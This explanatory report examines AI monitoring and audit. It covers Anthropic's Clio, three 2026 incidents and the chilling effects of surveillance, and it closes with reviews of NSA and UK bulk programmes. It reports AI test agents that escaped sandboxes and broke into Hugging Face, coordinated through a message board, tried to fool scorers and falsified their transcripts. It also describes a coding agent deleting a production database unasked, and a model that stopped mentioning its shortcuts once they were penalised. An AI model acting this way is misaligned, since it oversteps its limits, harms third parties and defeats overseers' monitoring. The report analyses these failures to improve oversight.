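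Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool has also uncovered misuse, including a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam meant to manipulate search engine rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did. Anthropic removed the network, which required tracing the activity to particular accounts. Privacy in such cases therefore depends on who may do that tracing and for what reasons, as well as on how Clio writes its summaries.

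Because of the minimum group size, Clio will also usually miss one person planning an attack, so it can't replace the classifiers and reviewers that look for individuals. It works best on large campaigns and widespread habits, such as many people using a model for the same questionable purpose. Software still has to process every conversation, and the provider has to store conversations long enough to group them, so this kind of later analysis would not cover customers with zero data retention.

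Clio may be most valuable for finding a provider's own mistakes. Anthropic used it to compare what its classifiers flagged with what people were doing, and found that the classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers' CVs as misuse of personal data and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics as violence. Correcting such errors means the provider blocks fewer requests and reviewers see fewer private chats.

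Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. In a pilot that spring, Anthropic let three outside research institutions use it to design and run their own studies of Claude's users. Until then, outsiders had to rely on either analyses published by AI companies, which often focused on the companies' own questions, or public chat collections that overrepresent casual use.

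## Three incidents: when warning signs appeared and when someone acted

Detection delay has several parts. A log can contain a warning for weeks before any software flags it, the alert can sit unread, and whoever reads it can decide it doesn't matter. Three incidents that culminated in 2026 are documented well enough to date four events in each: the first sign in the record, the first alert, the first human decision and the first effective action.

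### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the tests in closed environments without direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full ability. Some of the agents escaped these environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

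The dates below come from a technical report OpenAI published in August and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report by the IT company noze. Times are in UTC.

| | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First sign in the record | 20 April: an agent saves a file where it shouldn't | 11 July, 04:38: a server discloses internal data to the agents |
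| First alert | 27 June: a security tool flags agents probing the internal network | During the intrusion: several tools produce signals, but nobody raises their priority |
| First human decision | 27 June: on-call staff let the test continue | 13 July: staff cut the intruder's network access |
| First effective action | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin stopping the tests | 13 July: the same step ends the intrusion |

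In April, an agent saved a file in a store of software packages that many agents shared. The file would not have alarmed anyone. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. By late May, agents were using the store as a message board, and some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed an agent doing each of these things about six weeks before the break-in.

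The 27 June alert led responders to the right test. They found the message board and saw that agents were using the store to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, withdrew the credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response didn't know about the message board, although both the team in May and the responders in June had seen it.

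Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. From 11 to 13 July, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The damage to customers was small. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

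Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to software that used a language model to sort and connect security signals. noze says the attack was able to continue because such signals weren't connected. Both accounts can be right if the software connected the signals late. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that inadequate weekend cover was part of the problem.

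### How OpenAI learned of its part

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Its report dates this contact to 17 July, but software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) puts it on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

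On 19 July a security tool flagged odd use of credentials inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face the next day to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and had come across OpenAI's name in its own investigation. OpenAI discovered its role a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

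Even then, staff took five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert to stop the tests. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now requires staff to dismiss an alarm or pause the activity within one hour. Had that limit applied on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

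### What an earlier stop would have changed

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were very open about their intentions in their reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning about the attack: "This is arguably unauthorized." But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar problem, or agents that kept their intentions out of their reasoning.

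An alert also has to lead to a decision. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, which was more warning than OpenAI now says its monitor would have given, but staff let the test continue.

Stopping the test that day might have achieved little on its own. During the interruption in early July, staff repaired the software, which closed one route to the internet, but they did not learn why so many agents were trying to get out. Agents found another route within about a day of the restart.

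OpenAI found the explanation when it later reviewed the records. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The reviewers also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for working around broken tools. A monitor that checked one command at a time could not have revealed either fact.

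The same pattern was already visible in May. The agent that first attacked the store had a task that depended on web pages it couldn't open, and the agent that left the first note was missing a file. If OpenAI had looked in early June for what these agents had in common, it might have removed impossible tasks, or let agents give up on them, before the July tests. Fewer agents might then have looked for a way out, although some would probably still have cheated on tasks that were hard but possible.

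These tests had no users, so software could have read every step without exposing anyone's conversations. Privacy was therefore not a good reason to leave the tests unmonitored. The agents did later collect other people's data, but only because nobody had stopped them.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. Its own logs covered only part of the attack. Investigators got much of the rest from records on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. They retrieved these records while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them with Hugging Face's logs. noze reports that a simple search of the record found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded the rest.

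Hugging Face used AI agents to work through the record, and they did in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' live filters blocked the requests. The requests had to include large numbers of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish people studying an attack from people carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

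In this case, a live monitor's false alarm interfered with a retrospective audit when the victim needed to know what the intruder had taken. Hugging Face still finished the analysis quickly, so the false alarm probably just caused a delay, but a smaller company without a suitable model and the hardware to run it might have been unable to continue. Hugging Face does not want providers to drop their filters. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, which also keeps stolen credentials from being sent outside the company.

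Providers can reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). But verification requires the provider to know more about its customers, and a company that has never been attacked may not think to apply.

An outside review shows how much work a thorough audit can take. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers found during six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used the board and 700 joined the attack.

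The review changed the explanation of the attack. Early accounts described agents stealing answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. Many had already worked out the answers and wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them.

That belief gave the agents a motive to tamper with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read. Even so, an auditor shouldn't rely on a record that the agent can alter. Comparing the agents' records with logs from a separate system, as Hugging Face did, is a sensible protection.

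### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

| | What happened |
|---|---|
| First sign in the record | By June 2025: references to violence in her ChatGPT account |
| First alert | June 2025: OpenAI's scanning systems flag the account |
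| First human decision | June 2025: OpenAI closes the account and decides not to tell the police |
| First effective action | None before the shooting |

OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that systems that scan for misuse detected the account and that OpenAI banned it in June 2025. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes a statement in which the company said it had considered a referral but found that the activity fell short of its threshold. Global News reports that after the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had opened a second account, despite a system meant to catch people who return after a ban. OpenAI then contacted the Canadian police.

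Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes a claim filed in British Columbia in March by the mother of a wounded girl. She alleges that OpenAI's moderators saw an imminent risk of serious harm and that its leaders declined to alert the police. Victims' families filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed thirty more in September (New York Times, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the survivors accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety.

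The Government of British Columbia (2026) has made similar accusations. It refers to "explicit, flagged threats" and says that OpenAI's safety teams flagged violent prompts but the company's leadership did not notify the police. In July the province was preparing its own lawsuit, according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*.

| | Confirmed by OpenAI | Alleged by the families, survivors or province |
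|---|---|---|
| What the chats showed | Misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" | Explicit threats and planning for a mass attack |
| How staff saw the danger | They considered telling the police | Moderators saw an imminent risk |
| Why the police didn't hear | The activity fell short of the referral threshold | Leaders declined to alert them and protected the company's image |

In both versions, the software found the account and people knew about it, so the failure was in what they decided next. The remedy depends on which version is right. If OpenAI's version is complete, staff applied a rule that was too strict. If the plaintiffs are right, the staff closest to the evidence judged the risk correctly but their superiors overruled them, and a looser rule alone would not fix that.

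The earlier formula for the harm that review prevents, r_R × (1 − F), assumes that someone stops the harm in every flagged case. A more realistic version multiplies it by a, the share of flagged cases in which someone takes action that works. In June 2025 all the harm still lay ahead, so F was zero. With recall (r_R) of 0.9 and a of 0.5, review would prevent 45% of the harm. Raising recall to 0.99 would add only 4.5 percentage points, while raising a to 0.75 would add 22.5. A company in this position would therefore prevent more harm by improving its decisions about flagged cases than by improving its classifier.

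Faster interception would have changed little. Even if OpenAI had immediately refused every violent message, she could still have planned the attack without ChatGPT. OpenAI used a stronger form of interception when it closed her account, but she got around the closure.

Better after-the-fact review could have helped more. If OpenAI had linked the second account to the first, its staff could have reconsidered the case with newer evidence, although how much that would have helped depends on what she wrote there. A second reviewer with the power to refer borderline cases might also have reached a different decision in June. A referral would have given the police a chance to act, though they might not have been able to do anything lasting about a teenager's messages eight months before the attack.

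Telling the police about every such account would be a poor rule. Suppose a provider closes 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and one owner in 2,000 later attacks someone. Referring them all would report five future attackers and 9,995 other people to the police. Officers might give each report less attention when they have so many. The right threshold depends on how often referred users turn out to be dangerous, which OpenAI's published total of referrals doesn't show.

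### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the company's entire live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

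| | What happened |
|---|---|
| First sign in the record | 24 April: the agent, working on a problem in a test environment, issues a deletion command that nobody requested |
| First alert | None in time: Railway's system asks for no confirmation |
| First human decision | After the deletion: Crane has to restore the service |
| First effective action | Recovery, after an outage of about 30 hours |

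The account of what went wrong comes mostly from Crane's post on X. The deletion almost certainly happened on 24 April, because Crane published the post on 25 April and wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to 25 April.

It is less clear how much data PocketOS recovered. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion erased months of data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also records significant data loss. ChatAI, a minor outlet, adds that Railway's chief executive helped to restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, but that PocketOS expected a full reconstruction to take weeks. The company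 evidently recovered enough data to operate again, though perhaps not all of it.

No person could have read an alert and stopped this deletion in nine seconds. Because the deletion took a single call, there may have been nothing left to interrupt once the call had gone through, so a live check would have had to come before it. Software that blocked the deletion of live databases, or a requirement for a second confirmation, could have prevented the deletion. Asking the user to approve the step would have been less reliable because people readily approve such requests, though a clear warning about the live database might have stood out.

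Ordinary precautions, such as a narrower access token and a separate backup, might have protected PocketOS's data as well as any monitor. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's complaint that the agent's token let it reach beyond the test environment and that the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data. A narrower token would have kept the agent from deleting the database, and a separate backup from the night before would have limited the loss to a day's data at most.

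Later review could still help other customers. The agent afterward stated that it had guessed instead of checking and had run a destructive command that nobody asked for. This statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a convincing explanation of almost any mistake. The record of its commands and permissions is more useful because Railway and its customers can use it to see what they need to change. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

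### The cases that are missing

All three incidents became public because something had gone badly wrong. Prevented harm goes unreported, whether a live check blocks the deletion of a database or an engineer fixes a fault that an auditor found. These cases therefore can't show how often live monitoring or retrospective audit succeeds unnoticed, or which does so more often.

Some failures go unnoticed too. While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that models in other tests had used a few exposed accounts on outside services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still ranks the intrusion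 as the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified, but that ranking covers only what the company's searches have found.

The human decisions also look easier in hindsight than they were. The on-call staff at OpenAI may have correctly dismissed dozens of similar alerts before 27 June, and most people whose accounts OpenAI closes for violent content presumably never attack anyone. To judge those decisions fairly, an outside reviewer would need a random sample of the alerts staff dismissed and the cases they chose not to refer, and the outcome of each.

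## Whether being recorded or watched changes what people do

Monitoring can affect people whose conversations nobody flags or reads. If they learn that a provider stores chats and sometimes contacts the police, they may stop asking lawful questions. Counts of stored or read conversations don't measure this chilling effect.

### The steps in the argument

Suppose a woman worries that her nephew is drifting towards an extremist group and wants to ask a chatbot how such groups recruit teenagers. She believes the provider keeps her chats, fears that a stranger might misread them and report her, and decides not to ask. To show that recording deters people in this way, researchers would need separate evidence for the belief, the fear and the decision.

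| Step | Evidence needed | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| She believes someone may record her | What users know or assume about monitoring | She has never thought about it |
| She expects a cost | What users fear, and from whom | She thinks nobody would care |
| She gives up something lawful | A fall in the activity itself, compared with similar but less sensitive activity | She needs the answer and asks anyway |

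People can believe they are being watched without changing what they do. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring them, but 89.1% reported no change in their behaviour.

Other groups reported more change after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Techlicious describes a Pew Research Center poll in which 25% of respondents said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat because of possible government surveillance, and 17% had changed how they searched the internet. In a survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28% of the members who replied said they had censored themselves. Worried writers may have been more likely to reply, and people can misremember or exaggerate how much they changed. Records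 of what people read and searched for avoid these problems.

### Wikipedia reading after the Snowden disclosures

The leaked documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The NSA had been running it for years, but the public only learned of it in June 2013. Researchers could therefore compare behaviour before and after the public knew about the surveillance.

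Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list. Average monthly views fell by 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual trend, he fitted this model:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013

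Here the variable "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the immediate change, and β₃ is the change in the trend.

Penney left the article on Hamas out of his main analysis because two wars in Gaza had raised its monthly views from a typical 72,000 to as many as 1.2 million. Views of the other 47 articles dropped immediately by just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, but then began falling by about 26,000 a month. With the Hamas article included, the immediate drop was larger, but the change in trend was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for a lasting chill therefore depends on excluding one article, though Penney had good reason to exclude it.

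He also compared the most sensitive articles with others that should not have worried anyone.

| Articles | Immediate change in views | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism-related articles | −26% | Changed from rising to falling |
| Domestic security agencies | −19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | −2%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
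| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Kept rising |

The security articles are the most useful comparison because they probably attract similar readers. Their 19% drop could be due to chance, but it is not much smaller than the 26% drop for the sensitive articles. When Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next, the gap widened, with drops of 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the security articles. But he analysed the groups separately, and a direct test of the difference between them would be stronger evidence. If the 15% drop across Wikipedia had nothing to do with surveillance, about ten percentage points of the drop in his main analysis still need explaining.

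Penney's findings became evidence in the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit against the NSA, and the US Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to criticise them. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) found that 35 of the 48 Wikipedia articles had reached their highest monthly readership before May 2013. This objection is weak because an article that a news story made popular in 2012 could still have lost readers because of the disclosures. He also objected that only half of the monthly totals fell within the model's 95% confidence interval. But a confidence interval for a trend line shows uncertainty about the line, and individual months can often fall outside it.

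Salzberg's point about timing is much stronger. The *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) notes that total views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, so the disclosures, which came later, can't have started the fall. The Boston Marathon bombing in April may have drawn readers to articles about terrorism, and their interest may then have faded. Salzberg also extended the data to 2018, with a gap of ten months, and found no long-term decline. Penney's results are therefore consistent with a temporary chill but don't establish one, and the evidence for a permanent chill is poor.

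### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had better controls. They followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the same government list, from volunteers asked to suggest embarrassing searches, and from Google's most popular searches that year. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

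search volume = β × sensitivity × after + term effect + country effect + week effect

The last three terms control for each search term's usual popularity, differences between countries, and changes that affected all searches in a given week. A negative β means searches for sensitive terms fell relative to other searches after the disclosures.

Searches for terms more likely than average to get someone into trouble with the US government fell by about two points on an index that averaged 13, which the researchers describe as a fall of roughly 10%. The drop was larger in the United States, at about 3.3 points. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend.

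The researchers found no such fall when they tested June 2012 as a false date for the disclosures, so the season probably doesn't explain the result. When they used only the five weeks on either side of the actual disclosures, the American estimate barely changed. That window opened more than two weeks after the Boston bombing, so the first surge of interest in terrorism can't explain the fall, though a slow decline in that interest might have contributed.

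The "sensitive" search terms were not very sensitive, since those on the government list averaged only 1.62 out of 5 for how likely they were to get someone in trouble with the government, and they included "agriculture". Google publishes an index instead of the number of searches, so it is hard to say how many searches people gave up. Some people may have moved to a search engine that promised more privacy, but the best known, DuckDuckGo, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

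*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat about an earlier version of the study, called the American change "small but definite" and said that reports of Americans having stopped searching for forbidden words were wildly exaggerated. According to the post, that version found no change in other countries. The 2015 version did find a change there, so the international result may be less robust than the American one.

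*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* seems at first to contradict these findings. It used data from Bing and other sources to track Americans' interest in privacy until January 2014. In the week after the disclosures, the share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for "royal baby" on the day Prince George was born. Use of Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10%, but only for a few weeks.

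Both sets of findings can be true. Avoiding a search takes no effort, unlike installing Tor, so people may stop searching for a few topics without becoming more interested in privacy generally. The search data make a modest chilling effect likely, at least in the United States.

### Live watching compared with storage

The Snowden studies can't show whether live monitoring or storage deters people more, because the disclosures involved both. The leaked slides described real-time access to companies' data, and other reports that day revealed that phone companies were handing over their customers' call records. Marthews and Tucker acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Salzberg likewise objected that Penney could not tie the fall in readership to Upstream, the programme Wikimedia was challenging, which searches internet traffic in transit.

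There is some reason to expect stored records to deter people more than live checks do. Penney doubts that many readers feared prosecution for opening a Wikipedia article. He finds a broader explanation by the legal scholar Daniel Solove more plausible, which is that people worry about later embarrassment, identity theft or officials labelling them as deviant. A live check that keeps no record removes most of those risks. But users are more likely to notice a live check, since a refused request or an ended chat reminds them that they are being monitored. They may never notice a log, so it could deter fewer people even though it exposes them to more risk.

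Penney later compared several kinds of deterrent in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, a survey that asked people how they would respond to four hypothetical situations. Their answers may differ from what they would actually do. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) is more relevant to storage because it studies how describing a chatbot as ephemeral affects people's perceptions of disclosure.

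A provider could compare the two methods by assigning users at random to a live check with no storage, to storage with later review, or to both. It would tell each group truthfully which terms applied, then count how many people in each group asked lawful but sensitive questions. Detecting a small effect would require a large experiment. If 20% of users normally asked such a question and storage reduced this to 18%, the provider would need about 6,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

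### What chatbot users say and do

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of chatbot users based on hypothetical scenarios, 82% of respondents considered chat data sensitive. They were no more willing to accept others using it when the purpose was to fight terrorism or study AI risks. Respondents also didn't want to give chatbots access to their emails, search history or devices, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. Agents often need such access to be useful.

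Many users don't know or don't believe the retention terms. Comments collected in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) include doubts about whether the delete button deletes anything and a guess that OpenAI archives as much as it can. If many people think this way, shortening the retention period may do little to reduce chilling effects unless someone independent confirms that the company deletes the data.

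*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried about surveillance and criminal charges. But participants also said that the chatbots' follow-up questions encouraged them to reveal more. The study found no evidence that popular chatbots engage in proactive surveillance, but that finding is too reassuring as a general statement, since OpenAI scans conversations for misuse and refers some users to the police.

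Studies of what people type to chatbots often find that they disclose too much. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), eight of ten participants showed no sign of protecting sensitive details unless prompted. That sample is tiny, but *Disclose with Care* (2026) found a similar problem in an experiment in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic. Participants who could edit their transcripts afterwards with an AI's help revealed less identifying information.

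A chatbot that seems sympathetic may lead people to disclose even more. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when they felt a chatbot understood them. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father. Most said they did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations, yet about half wanted to know who could see their chats.

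These findings don't rule out a chilling effect. Studies of chats include only people who chose to use a chatbot, so they miss anyone who decided not to ask. People may also share freely because they have never thought about who might read their chats, and they might behave differently if they knew. An overseer could avoid a chilling effect by keeping its monitoring secret, so the absence of one is poor evidence that monitoring is harmless.

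EFF predicts that people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help if their chats lacked privacy protections. Its examples include questions about abortion pills, staying safe at a protest and escaping an abusive relationship. EFF is a campaigning organisation and offers no data to support the prediction, which is more plausible for these examples than for everyday questions because the people asking could be seriously harmed if the wrong person saw the chat. EFF wants AI companies to fight bulk demands for data in court, warn users before handing over their chats, and publish how many demands they receive. Publishing the numbers might reassure people that demands are rare, or it might remind them that their chats could be handed over.

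OpenAI's public statements about police referrals in 2026 created a natural experiment, as the Snowden disclosures did. The company could check whether lawful questions about extremism or violent thoughts became less common afterwards, compared with questions on unrelated subjects. Outsiders would need OpenAI's cooperation to do this, because they can't count ChatGPT conversations the way they can look up Wikipedia's published page views. Anthropic's pilot, in which outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's users, shows that such cooperation is possible. The most important question is whether people who are frightened by their own thoughts have stopped asking for help.

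### Why American courts rarely treat a chill as an injury

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury, present or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Courts have often refused to count a chilling effect as such an injury.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs argued that the US Army's system for gathering information on civilians discouraged them from exercising their right to free speech. The Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. The Court relied on *Laird* in dismissing a challenge to NSA surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a few months before Snowden's disclosures. As Penney recounts, it considered the plaintiffs' fears too speculative.

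Better statistics would solve only part of this problem. Even if surveillance deters one in ten people who would otherwise have read an article, that figure can't show that a particular plaintiff is one of them. If she says she is, a court may call her chill subjective. Because the surveillance is secret, she usually can't prove that the government recorded her. She also has to connect her injury to the programme she is challenging, and the Snowden studies can't separate the effects of one programme from those of another.

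An organisation that loses readers is better placed to sue over surveillance because it can point to its own loss. A court first dismissed Wikimedia's lawsuit for lack of standing, but an appeals court revived it. The case later ended on state secrets grounds, without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful. European courts, by contrast, have counted the feeling of constant surveillance among the harms of data retention.

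A person deterred by a company's monitoring has even less to rely on in an American court, because the First Amendment, which protects free speech, restrains only the government, as the Fourth does. A customer who stops asking questions because her provider reviews its logs can switch providers, but that helps only if the new one offers better terms.

### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

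Oversight can change what AI agents reveal, even though they have no lawful speech to lose. Google reported an example from a training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). A penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training only by the model's written reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk far more than it had.

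The change would also have lowered the maximum possible recall of a monitor that could recognise a shortcut only when the model mentioned it, from 88.8% to 63.6%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This resembles the chilling effect in people only to a limited extent. In both cases, something disappears from the record once it carries a penalty. But the woman with the nephew gives up a lawful question because she fears the consequences, and she is harmed by going without the answer. The model kept taking shortcuts and stopped mentioning many of them, more like a fraudster who switches to coded language. It didn't need to fear anything or know that anyone was watching, because training directly reinforced some outputs over others.

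The problem therefore arises when developers use an agent's log to decide what to penalise in training, not when they only store it. They can reduce the risk by penalising the shortcut rather than the sentence that admits to it, but this doesn't remove the risk. If they find shortcuts only by reading the model's reasoning, the model can still avoid the penalty by not mentioning them there. Training is less likely to teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts if developers find them from tool calls and their results.

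## What official reviews and court records show about results and misuse

AI companies mostly choose what to publish about their own monitoring. But governments have sometimes had to show outside reviewers the secret case files behind their surveillance, and courts have made companies explain what they store and who can see it. The resulting reviews and court records are better evidence of what overseers achieved and how they or others abused their access.

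### American phone records and Section 702

From late 2001, the NSA collected the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies. Each record showed the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what anyone said. The agency kept the records for five years. Analysts could start a search only with a number that a designated official had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts, its contacts' contacts and one step beyond that.

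A single approved search could therefore reach a great many people, so a small number of searches doesn't mean that few people are exposed. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps would return 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 numbers, and two steps would return 10,100. Real contacts overlap, so the true figures would be lower.

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, published a review of the programme based partly on classified briefings. Its chairman presented the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have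 found anyway. The records mostly duplicated what the FBI could learn by asking phone companies about particular suspects. The board recommended ending the programme and deleting the database.

In 2015 Congress left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request only those connected to a suspect. This was better for privacy but not much more productive. In 2020 the board reported that the new system had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI didn't already have.

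The board (PCLOB) was much more positive about Section 702, a law under which the NSA collects the communications of targeted foreigners outside the United States. Its separate 2014 report described about 30 cases in which this surveillance revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it supported an existing investigation.

Section 702 also collects Americans' messages with the foreign targets, and the FBI can search the stored results for an American's name or email address. IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks* quotes the board's 2023 finding that the programme makes the country safer, but that the government had not shown searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. According to excerpts compiled by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, the FBI struggled to give the board examples of criminal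 investigations in which such searches had unique value.

### The UK's Bulk Powers Review

Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) examined four powers of Britain's intelligence agencies. Three were already in use: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records about communications in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data. The fourth would let the agencies hack many devices at once. In his summary, *Bulk Powers Review* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2016), Anderson writes that there is a proven operational case for the first three and a distinct but unproven case for the fourth. Other methods could sometimes have achieved the same results, but often they would have been slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. The UK government's *Review of bulk powers published* highlights a kidnapping in Afghanistan as an example.

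The American and British verdicts differ partly because the programmes were different. In 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 phone numbers as starting points for searches of its phone records, and only to fight terrorism. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use communications data acquired in bulk in 2015. The British agencies also used their bulk powers against spies, hackers, organised crime and child sexual abuse, so the records had more chances to help. Britain kept its communications data for 12 months, compared with five years for the NSA's phone records.

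The reviewers also answered different questions. Anderson asked whether the powers worked and whether something else would have worked as well. He wasn't asked whether they were desirable or what safeguards they needed. The American board weighed the benefit of the phone records against the harm to privacy and free speech, so it could reject a programme that met both of Anderson's criteria.

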